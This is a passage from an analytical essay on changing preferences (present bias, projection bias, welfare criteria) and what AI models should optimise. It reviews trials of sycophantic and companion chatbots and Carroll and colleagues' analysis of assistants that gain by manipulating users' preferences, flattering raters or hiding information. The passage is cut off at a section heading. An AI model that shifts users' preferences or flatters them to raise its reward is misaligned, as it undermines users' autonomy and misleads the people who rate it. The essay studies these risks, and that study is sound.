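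A constant β cannot explain why the lead shrank. Participants gave every rating straight after a conversation, so present bias should have favoured the warm versions as much in the twentieth session as in the first. Participants may have become used to the warmth, which would be a change of state in Loewenstein and colleagues' broad sense, since it comes from the person's own past. Or they may have learned that the warmth was formulaic, though probably not that the answers were less useful than they had thought, since helpfulness ratings stayed stable. A break of a few weeks might help distinguish the two explanations, because people would probably stop being used to the warmth but remember what they had learned about it.

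Kirk and colleagues could also have asked participants on the first day how engaging they would find the model in week four. If participants had predicted that the lead would stay at 11 points, they would have failed to foresee how their reactions would change. If they had predicted a lead of 4 points, their high first ratings would show only that they enjoyed the first conversation.

The trial also measured liking and wanting separately. Participants' sadness at the end of their conversations rose by about two points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. For 23 percent of all participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, which may partly explain it. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible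 effect on emotional or social health.

This combination resembles a habit that people keep up against their better judgement, as a present-biased person might. However, the trial required a conversation every weekday, so it does not show how often participants would have chosen to have one. Asking them in advance how much they wanted to use such a model after the trial, then recording how much they used it, would have been a better test.

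Flattery seems to stay appealing longer than friendliness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those who used an assistant discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions, often something unwise they were doing or considering, such as neglecting their sleep. One assistant agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them.

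Participants consistently rated the agreeable assistant as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. Their sense that it understood them grew over time. But participants who used the agreeable assistant were less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

Learning can lower users' ratings only if they discover that something was wrong. These participants may have had little opportunity to find out whether the agreement was deserved. They may also not have connected their lower satisfaction with friends to the assistant. Even a late rating does not reflect harm that the user does not trace back to the answer.

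In another of their studies, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of assistant, which were unlabeled, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A separate group of 228 people, who did not talk to the assistants, had said that they wanted understanding and validation much more from people close to them than from AI.

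This comes close to an advance rating, and it suggests a possible conflict between what people say they want from an assistant and what they choose. But the two groups were different people, and the first group was not asked to pick an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues could have asked the 500 participants to choose from written descriptions before the conversations. Even then, someone who switched from the neutral assistant to the agreeable one might have learned that agreement was more pleasant, or more useful, than she had expected.

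Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tracked 2,302 British participants for two to three weeks after a single conversation with GPT-4o. About 75 percent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed these topics felt slightly worse than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. This does not look like a case of people enjoying something that later leaves them worse off.

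Participants rated the advice immediately and said at the follow-up whether it had made them feel better. Because these questions were different, the answers do not show how anyone's opinion of the advice changed. Asking the first questions again at the follow-up would have shown this, and asking participants beforehand what kind of advice they wanted would have recorded their preferences before they received any.

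Opinions of an assistant can also change within days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed more than whether it had personal information about the user. One group's assistant kept no memory of earlier sessions, so any change in that group's opinions must have come from the users or from the topics, which varied daily. Asking people on the first day to predict their fifth-day ratings would have shown whether they expected their opinions to change.

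*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It reports on 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, of whom 439 answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing. The study was observational, so people whose lives were going badly may have been more likely to keep using the service.

By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. They may have learned that the conversations did them little good, but they may also have become less lonely or lost interest. Those who continued did not necessarily approve of doing so, since a present-biased person can keep using something she would rather give up. If users had said in the first survey whether they wanted to be using chatbots a year later, their answers would have shown who continued against their own plans.

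## Arguments over which preference counts as the person's own

A researcher could ask the student at breakfast, at 11 p.m. and a week later what he wants, learn exactly why his answers differ, and still not know which answer to act on. Economists and philosophers disagree about how to decide, and some doubt that any of these preferences is more truly his than the others.

### Siding with the plan

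O'Donoghue and Rabin admit in a footnote that welfare comparisons are "in principle problematic" when a person's preferences disagree at different times, because a change may help one of his selves and hurt another. They still favour the long-run view, which is what a fully informed person would wish for his future behaviour. One argument for this view is that β depends only on when someone is asked. Writing the essay is just as tiring and teaches the student just as much whether he thinks about it at breakfast or at 11 p.m., but at breakfast he weighs the effort and the learning evenly, while at 11 p.m. he discounts the learning merely because it comes later.

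Often the present-biased self and the long-run self would both call the outcome a mistake, so nobody has to choose between them. Suppose that filling in a form takes 10 units of effort today and 1 more for each day of delay, reaching 19 on the tenth day, when it is due. A naive person with a β of 0.8 compares 10 today with 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 tomorrow, so he waits, and he reasons the same way every day until the deadline. On the first day he would have counted the effort on the tenth day as 0.8 × 19 = 15.2, so even by his present-biased standard, filling in the form at once would have been better than waiting until the deadline.

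Most of O'Donoghue and Rabin's welfare comparisons roughly meet the test that one outcome is better from every vantage point. In 2015, they noted that this test and the long-run view often agree. Economists had not settled on a criterion, but O'Donoghue and Rabin predicted that the long-run view would come to be seen as the best single one.

The essay case is harder because the student prefers the finished text at 11 p.m., and anyone who sides with his plan overrules him. He may have judged the text's value less well when he made the plan. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Krügel and Uhl cite the economist Thomas Schelling for the similar idea that the "impulsive self" may be the only one that understands how good indulgence is.

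A defender of the plan can reply that setting β to 1 still counts the effort at 11 p.m. in full and removes only the extra weight that present bias adds. The reply works if the planner knows what the moment will be like, which is why O'Donoghue and Rabin say "fully informed". A student who predicts at breakfast that the effort will be 8, when it will actually be 11, does not meet that condition.

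Some economists also count the moments from which the student could consider this evening, and only during the evening itself does the student favour the finished text. Bernheim and Rangel point out that counting actual decisions could give the opposite result, because people may mostly make such choices when the temptation is in front of them. An unusual situation may also be the best one for deciding well.

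### Siding with the person who lives with the consequences

Krügel and Uhl quote Read and van Leeuwen for the opposing view that the relevant preferences "are those that will prevail when the consequences occur". People choose things for their consequences, and the person who experiences those consequences is usually best able to judge their value.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a philosophy book about making decisions when one's values will change, contains a case that makes this view attractive. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety, if he pays £50 now. He would enjoy it enormously today but probably won't at ninety. Few people would tell him to buy it based on how he feels now. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, someone with projection bias wants to please his later self and only misjudges how, so an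 adviser who sides with the later preference is helping him do what he already intended.

But not everyone intends this. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, even though he correctly predicts that once he has retired he will want the money to go to his children instead. Counting only the later preference would give his present conviction about charity no weight.

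One reply is to limit the principle to tastes. Only the ninety-year-old can tell what a ride feels like at ninety, but a retired Fernando has no special insight into the value of charity. The distinction seems right in these two cases, but many choices mix taste and conviction. The office workers who ordered fruit in advance may have been acting on both.

The later preference can also depend on the choice itself. Cheragh, also from Pettigrew's book, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the novel will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. An adviser who always sides with the later self would have to tell her that either choice is wrong.

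### Conflicts between selves

Krügel and Uhl object to siding with either the earlier plan or the later craving. Economists who think a man is present-biased call him sophisticated for binding himself to eat fruit tomorrow, while those who think his preferences depend on his state attribute the same choice to projection bias. Without disputing what people did, an official who wants them to eat fruit can therefore call the later craving a bias, and one who wants to let them have chocolate can call the earlier plan a bias.

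Krügel and Uhl suggest treating such cases as conflicts between selves, none of which has the true preference. They take the idea from Schelling, who wrote in 1984 about "alternating preferences" that can change over years, days or even minutes. As a boy, he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's first Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one fewer blanket. The warm boy made that decision at bedtime, but the cold boy who woke in the night, too cold to go and look for the blanket, swore to put it back the next day. At the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, and he always left the blanket off.

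Krügel and Uhl find the young Schelling's behaviour very similar to that of the customers who ordered coats on cold days and returned them, which Conlin and colleagues explained as misprediction. But after the first night, Schelling almost certainly knew what it was like to wake up cold, and he just cared more about Antarctica when he was warm.

On this view, each self harms the other. Krügel and Uhl compare the two selves to neighbours in the disputes that the economist Ronald Coase analysed, where protecting one side always harms the other. Which self has the right to prevail is then a political question that economics cannot answer. They want outsiders to leave people to manage themselves.

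The difficulty of telling the causes apart is not enough to support this conclusion. An outsider who doesn't know why a choice changed can't infer that both choices were equally sound. A student who misreads a due date, for example, has made a mistake even if nobody else can detect it. Krügel and Uhl could answer that their argument is about the burden of proof, since they offer their view as the more cautious one until someone has established a bias.

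When outsiders don't intervene, however, they favor whichever self can act. In Schelling's story that was the warm boy, who won only because the cold one couldn't face getting out of bed.

### Whether projection bias requires forgetting

Krügel and Uhl accept that projection bias exists but doubt it explains much behaviour in recurring situations. Projection bias is a false belief, so the person must be unaware of it. A customer who sent back a winter coat because it was too warm, and remembers this when she orders another on the next cold day, is therefore knowingly disagreeing with her later self rather than simply mispredicting what she will want.

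They do not think the same argument applies to present bias. The pull of immediate rewards seems largely innate, so people can still feel it even when they know about it.

But naivety about present bias is also a false belief, and it seems to persist despite a great deal of experience. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe people who predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet, quit smoking or write a referee's report tomorrow. These people could see that something is wrong by remembering the previous day, and Krügel and Uhl require only the same of the customer with the coat. If hundreds of failures do not correct these people's belief about themselves, returning a few coats may not correct the customer's.

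O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this as a familiar pattern but do not measure it. Someone who says "tomorrow" every day may be making a resolution more than a forecast. The experimental evidence is mixed, since Zhang's participants soon learned from experience but Read and van Leeuwen's office workers apparently had not.

A person can also remember a disappointment clearly but draw the wrong lesson from it. The customer may conclude that the coat was badly made, or that the company's sizes run small, and order a different one on the next cold day. Projection bias therefore does not require the "complete absentmindedness" that Krügel and Uhl say it does. Their argument is more convincing when someone repeatedly makes the same choice and has nothing else to blame, such as a person who orders the same salad from the same canteen every day and always regrets it at lunch.

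### Counting only choices that nothing contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without asking what a person truly wants. They rank option x above option y if, in every situation the analyst counts as relevant, the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this rule never produces a cycle, such as ranking x above y, y above z and z above x, and that no other rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

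To apply the rule, the analyst has to separate the features of an option from the circumstances of choosing it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature. The description "chosen by the student at 11 p.m." no longer applies if someone else chooses, so the time of choice is a circumstance. Choices made at different times can therefore contradict each other. They treat hunger differently, by including in each option a description of what the person gets in each state of hunger.

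Suppose the student can have hints, a good draft or a draft full of errors. If he is present-biased, he chooses the hints at breakfast and the good draft at 11 p.m., and he never takes the bad draft when he could have the good one. The rule ranks the good draft above the bad one but does not rank the hints against the good draft, which was the comparison in dispute.

It works better for a student who has a β of 1 and is exhausted only on some nights. If fatigue counts as a state in the same way as hunger, his options are plans such as "hints if rested, the good draft if exhausted". He would choose that plan at breakfast, and his choices at night would be consistent with it. But the analyst can describe his options this way only if she knows that fatigue, rather than the approach of the work, changed his mind. She may not be able to infer this from his choices alone.

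Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood his options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing, but their decision to cross isn't evidence that they prefer being injured. Errors of attention, memory and forecasting all qualify. The analyst can discard the student's plan if he had no idea at breakfast how exhausted he would be, or his choice at night if he did not realize then how much learning he would lose. Present bias need not involve any such error, since a student with a β of 0.7 may know exactly what he is giving up.

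Bernheim and Rangel think the student cannot settle the matter by saying which of the two choices he wants to be held to. He has to answer before the moment arrives, and a choice made in advance cannot show that choices made in advance are the better guide. Asking him whether to trust that answer would raise the same question again.

They get a sharper result for someone who has a fixed sum to spend over a lifetime, if only choices that settle the whole plan at one moment count. They prove that the best plan is then the one she likes most at the start. If she preferred another plan at the start, she would also prefer some plan that begins with slightly different spending. She cannot later change what she has already spent, so no later choice can contradict that preference. This does not resolve the student's case. Hints and a draft differ only from 11 p.m. onwards, so his choice that night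 covers the whole difference and still contradicts his plan.

### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew wrote his book after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself as a collective whose members have different values. In his account, the overall utility of an outcome is a weighted average of its utility to each member. His project description at the University of Bristol compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgements into a single estimate of future sea level.

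Suppose that writing the essay is worth 2 to the student when he is rested and −1 when he is exhausted. If w is the weight of the rested self, he should write when

w × 2 − (1 − w) × 1 > 0

This holds whenever w is above one third. Averaging settles cases that Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves undecided, and it accounts for how much each self cares.

However, it requires a common scale, and Schelling thought that comparing such differences between selves might be impossible. The present-biased student shows what can go wrong. At breakfast β multiplies everything that he is weighing up, so an analyst could record the value of writing as 2 or as 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and either figure would fit every choice he makes about that evening. At night the value is −1. If the breakfast self has a weight of 0.4, the two scales give

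0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2

0.4 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.04

He should write according to the first and take the finished text according to the second. One method Pettigrew examines for putting selves on one scale is the Zero-One Rule, which sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1. With only two options, this treats every disagreement as equally strong, so two selves with equal weights always tie when they disagree.

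Money paid later might provide a scale, as it does in Strack and Taubinsky's method. The student would value writing at $2 at breakfast and at −$1.43 at night, which slightly favours the finished text if the weights stay the same. But the night figure is so large partly because he gives later money too little weight at that hour, so anyone who regards present bias as a distortion will not accept this scale either.

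Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to how much weight each self's preferences should get, including whether past selves should get any. His example of Blandine suggests a problem with giving more weight to preferences that last longer. She wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in it and now wants to study physics. If duration decided the matter, she might have to join a band for the sake of her past self.

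### Giving people opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden prefers not to rank the selves. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) defends consumers' freedom to choose without requiring their preferences to be coherent. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he argues that economists who want to correct biases imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychologists can explain why people's choices vary with context without classing some as correct and others as errors. Looking for deeper preferences may not help, because people's sense of what matters in life may vary with context as much as their choice of snack.

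Sugden thinks even Bernheim and Rangel's method can rely on such an agent. He accepts that a woman has made a mistake if she picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. He is less sure about an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues, in which people valued the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its interest rate. When people who did not understand compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the payout-based value as correct. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. A person untrained in finance may have no separate belief about the payments to correct. Bernheim defends the method as correcting only people's errors of fact or logic, not their value judgements.

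Sugden instead asks what people would want for themselves, and answers that they would want more opportunity. A thirty-year-old choosing a pension wants a large one, without needing to know whether at eighty she will want to take a cruise, pay for her care or leave her money to a dog shelter. Similarly, the student is better off if he can get either hints or a draft, whichever he turns out to want.

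This is least convincing when people want fewer options. If the student asks the assistant at breakfast to refuse full drafts after 9 p.m., he gains an option in the morning and loses one at night, so a preference for more opportunity does not show whether he should have this lock. Sugden concedes that his book says relatively little about people who admit to self-control problems, and that he may have been too casual in doubting how common they are. Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, two of the critics he answers, object that people may also value a sense of agency for its own sake. Sugden replies that people can look after their agency, like their health, through the options they choose. *Taking psychology seriously* argues that opportunities are not enough, because people also need certain capabilities to feel in control of their actions.

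Sugden allows others to correct people's mistakes if those people acknowledge them. Most consumers would admit they don't read the small print in their insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. Car buyers who believe they already account properly for fuel costs have no such reason to accept a rule that corrects their choices.

### Whether the cause settles whose preference counts

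Even a good test for present bias would not by itself settle the dispute, because the cause of a change in preference does not determine which preference should prevail. Consider a patient who is well rested on the day before an operation and says that he will manage without strong painkillers. At 3 a.m. after the operation, he is exhausted and in severe pain, and he asks for them. His preference has changed with his state, yet almost everyone would side with the later one, because he is now the one who would get the relief and he knows far better than he did the day before how bad the pain is.

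That same night he announces that he is giving up his university course because he can't face the work. Exhaustion and pain have again changed his mind, but a good friend would tell him to wait until he has slept, because he would live with this decision for years, mostly rested and free of pain. So a preference does not gain authority just because it comes later and depends on a state. Read and van Leeuwen's principle leads to the right advice in both cases, as long as one looks at the state in which the consequences fall and not at which choice came last.

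The essay is harder to evaluate because its consequences fall in two states. The student bears the effort while he is exhausted and uses what he has learned when he is rested. Suppose the effort has a disutility of 11 at 11 p.m., and he values the learning at 10 while exhausted but at 12 once rested. At breakfast, when he imagines an effort of only 8, he would value writing at 12 − 8 = 4. At 11 p.m. he would value it at 10 − 11 = −1. If each consequence is valued in the state in which he experiences it, writing is worth 12 − 11 = 1, so he should keep to his plan, though the benefit is much smaller than he thought when he made it.

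A single state can also affect both what a person feels and how well he chooses. Bernheim and Rangel discuss anxiety attacks that are extremely unpleasant and leave people unable to decide anything. They think the analyst should estimate what someone who felt just as bad but could still decide would choose, rather than substitute the choices of a calm person. This gives full weight to the person's distress while disregarding his choices during the attack.

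Sometimes people agree on why a person's preferences change but still dispute which preference counts as the person's own. Fernando can predict how his priorities will shift when he retires, and nobody suspects him of present bias or of a mistake about the future. He still has to decide whether to bind his older self to his current view of charity.

Proof that the patient is present-biased would not settle whether to refuse his request either. Suppose his β is 0.7, and the painkiller spares him pain worth 8 tonight but slows his recovery, a later harm worth 10. He asks for it because 8 is more than 0.7 × 10 = 7. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's standard, he would be better off without it. That does not entitle a nurse to withhold it from a man who understands what it will do to his recovery and is asking for relief. If he had told her the day before to refuse him, that request would give her a better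 reason to hesitate than the size of his β does.

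## What an assistant should optimise when the cause is unknown

The student asks for finished text at 11 p.m., and the assistant has to answer without knowing whether he is present-biased, exhausted or both. It could ask him, but he may not know either. Its developer faced the same problem earlier, when she chose which of his judgements to reward in training.

### Five possible targets

The immediate rating is the easiest target to optimise, because developers already collect it through comparisons and thumbs buttons. But an assistant that learns from it writes the essay for both the present-biased student and the exhausted one, when only the exhausted student is well served by that.

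To train on the advance plan, the developer needs users to say in the morning which answer they want that night, or to state a general aim such as learning to write better. The assistant then gives hints to the present-biased student, but also to a student who has fallen ill since making the plan. It also inherits any projection bias in the plans, so it may ask too much of tired users every night.

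Judgements in hindsight are harder to collect. The developer would have to reach users again after days or weeks and work out which of many answers led to the result. Users who reply may differ from those who don't. A late judgement also mixes regret with what the user has learned since.

A weighted mix of these judgements seems to avoid relying on any one of them, but it requires data on all of them and a common scale. If hints lead by 2 at breakfast and finished text leads by 1 at night, weights of 0.4 for breakfast and 0.6 for night let hints win by 0.2. But a reward model learns these leads from how consistently people choose, so careless labelling shrinks them. If the student is distracted at breakfast and the learned lead for hints falls to 1, finished text wins by 0.2, even though he values both options as much as before.

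The user could also specify which judgement should prevail, for instance by telling the assistant to give only hints after 9 p.m., whatever he asks for later. To train for this, the developer needs conversations in which a user gives such an instruction and then contradicts it, along with a verdict on what the assistant should have done. If the user supplies the verdict, it may depend on when the developer asks him. Many users will never leave an instruction, and naive ones see no reason to. Even a careful user may write an instruction for ordinary nights without considering what the assistant should do when he has a fever.

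### A rule for acting without knowing the cause

Suppose the assistant knows that the student planned to write the essay himself. Let p be the probability that his late request comes from present bias. Let a be the cost of complying when his plan should have counted, and b the cost of holding him to the plan when it should not have. Complying has an expected cost of p × a, and holding to the plan has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. Complying is therefore better when

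p < b/(a + b)

If he is present-biased, writing is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to him once β is set to 1, so a is 2. Suppose the effort rises to 13 on a very bad night. Making him write would then leave him 13 − 10 = 3 worse off, so b is 3 and the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6.

The developer does not need to know p exactly. If her data show only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.5, complying is better throughout that range. A range from 0.3 to 0.8 leaves the question open:

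| Value of p | Expected cost of complying | Expected cost of holding to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

She could still choose the option with the smaller maximum loss relative to the other. In this range, complying is at most 1.0 worse than holding to the plan, and holding to the plan is at most 1.5 worse than complying, so this rule favours complying. But the rule is one way of handling ignorance, and someone who cared more about the 0.8 case could reasonably choose differently.

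Broken plans alone will seldom narrow p much, since by Strack and Taubinsky's theorem they rarely rule out p = 0. The developer would also need other data, such as prices or labels from the same user in different states.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the effort rises only to 11, b is 1 and the threshold falls to one third. Even the range from 0.2 to 0.5 is then too wide, because it includes the threshold.

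The rule assumes that the assistant should follow the student's plan if the cause is present bias and his request if the cause is a change of state. Someone who thinks an adult may act on his present bias if he wants to would set a to 0. This raises the threshold to 1, so the assistant should comply if there is any chance that the student is exhausted. Someone who thinks a decision the student made calmly should still bind him when he is tired would set b to 0, and the assistant should then not comply if there is any chance of present bias. Estimating p cannot settle this disagreement. The rule also treats the two causes as mutually exclusive, although a tired student may well be present-biased too.

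### When the assistant can change what people want

So far the student's preferences have changed without the assistant's influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider assistants that can change a user's preferences. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, but in a way that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

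Standard models of an AI system's task use one fixed reward function to score every outcome. Carroll and colleagues also let the score depend on the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. They count the system as influencing someone if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every best way of pursuing it influences them.

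They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence pays if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives no credit for improving on them, and influence can still pay |
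| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Little may be permitted beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Quick influence can still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A single set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
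| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Bob's case shows why optimising either real-time reward or final reward can encourage a system to influence people. He does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first one has a reward of −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one has a reward of 100. Under real-time reward, the total from converting him is positive from the third step. Final reward favours converting him immediately, because it counts only the converted Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

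Counting only Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he loses his faith, it will convert him back. This objective can also cause people's preferences to change. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to become one, but living as a poet will make him hate it.

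A developer could remove the incentive altogether only by forbidding any effect on how preferences develop, but a tutor or therapist with no such effect is not much use. A shorter horizon does not solve the problem either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait brings an immediate reward but makes users distrust the service later, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

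ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence when everyone the person might become would welcome it. The system may act only in ways that each reachable reward function ranks at least as high as doing nothing. Among these, it must choose one that no alternative improves on for one reward function without doing worse on another. This rule treats the student's two selves alike, but what it permits depends on what he would do without the assistant. If he would write the essay alone, hints pass because they make the writing easier and both selves prefer them to no assistant. Finished text fails because, although he would prefer it at 11 p.m., at breakfast he would think it worse than writing alone. If he would otherwise copy an essay from a website, hints fail instead, because at 11 p.m. he would rather copy.

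Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants resembles the final-reward objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it and an assistant can gain by flattering them or hiding information. This comparison depends on simplifications, and each failure comes from a small invented example, which shows that an objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. But they assume throughout that the system knows the person's reward functions and how these change, so the problem they describe does not come from missing data.

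An assistant could remove the conflict between the student's plans at breakfast and his requests at 11 p.m. by persuading him that learning to write is pointless. The two would then agree, and a developer who looked for broken plans would find none.

### Engagement and what people would rather want

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer, because they infer what users want from what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees that the guests have emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl because the guests seemed to like the crisps, even though some guests were hoping he would take it away.

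In their model each user has an impulsive self and a long-run self. A post or video is worth v to the long-run self while she is still interested, and costs her W in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each item she stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability m, whatever the long-run self wants, and Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness". If she visits at all, her average session and her net benefit are

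items = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. One user has q = 0.9 and m = 0. She watches ten videos on average, wants all of them, and gains 20. Another has q = 0.8 and m = 5/6. She wants five videos and watches five more because she can't stop, so she gains 10 − 5 = 5. A company that measures only session length sees ten videos in both cases.

Suppose the company makes the second user's videos still more moreish. Her sessions lengthen and her benefit falls, reaching zero at 15 videos. Past that point, she foresees that a visit isn't worth it and stops coming. So the content that maximises engagement gives her no benefit, even though the company in this model earns nothing from her attention and only wants to please her. Engagement is a good guide to users' benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

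The company can use a small survey to find out which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. The company can also ask how long people had meant to stay. It should not aim only to minimise the time people regret, because that time is also zero for people who never visit. An assistant's developer could ask the same questions about long conversations.

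The model treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones, so it favours the plan by assumption. Under this model, an exhausted student's request for finished text counts as an impulse if he had planned otherwise. Developers also can't rely only on asking people what they really want. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people can usually say which of two things they prefer but often can't tell how they came to prefer it. It recommends combining stated preferences with behaviour and other signals.

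Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried training on what people would rather want. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. From these answers they trained models that could predict both preferences for a new person. In the main experiment, with 6,488 people, each participant reacted to 42 articles and then received a recommendation from the ten that remained. For one group it was the article they would actually most want to read, and for another the one they would ideally want to. (A third group got a random article and rated it lower on every measure.)

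Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. These are the results for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed, with ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
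| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19 percent more per month for the service. A developer would pick the first column if they trained on clicks or enjoyment, and the second if they asked people whether they felt better off.

This shows that a system can learn people's ideals from their reactions to other content, and that many people appreciate the result. It is weaker evidence that they were better off. The ideal recommendations were more often articles such as personal finance tips, which help only readers who later act on them. Participants, however, gave their ratings as soon as they finished reading. They may also have felt they ought to value such articles, both when they stated their ideals and when they rated the outcome.

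The experiment does not test for present bias either. The people in the training study stated their actual and ideal preferences in the same sitting, so the study did not compare choices made in advance with choices made later. Someone who actually wants gossip and ideally wants financial advice might be present-biased, or tired, or might think that sensible people read financial advice.

### What developers say they aim for

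Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. Neither document makes the user's immediate wish the only target.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, right to make decisions about their own life, and long-term flourishing. It accepts reliance on Claude that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the constitution treats the case differently if they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

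If the student told Claude at breakfast that he wanted to learn to write, this passage supports giving him hints. But Anthropic also warns Claude against being paternalistic or assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and advises it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A question might remind the student of a plan he had forgotten. If he remembers the plan but no longer cares about it, his answer will only repeat the preference he has at 11 p.m. The phrase "on reflection" leaves open when he should reflect and whether he should be rested. It comes closest to what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, since it gives priority to preferences that survive reflection.

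OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could favour either answer to the student, because hints strengthen his ability to write and a draft respects what he has just chosen.

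A new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to infer what a user wants. An assistant that remembers the student's breakfast plan can at least detect the conflict. The document's "chain of command" ranks instructions by whether they came from OpenAI, developers or users, so it cannot resolve a conflict between two instructions from the same student.

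Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations already support the same answer. The student's request is difficult because the relevant considerations conflict.

Anthropic says on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals, and promises to report departures in places such as its system cards. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec and is exploring new training methods. The closest thing to a test is Sharma and colleagues' finding that one of Anthropic's reward models neither favoured nor penalised disempowering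 answers, but this does not show whether Claude follows its constitution when a user's plan and request conflict.

### Commitments that users set and can undo

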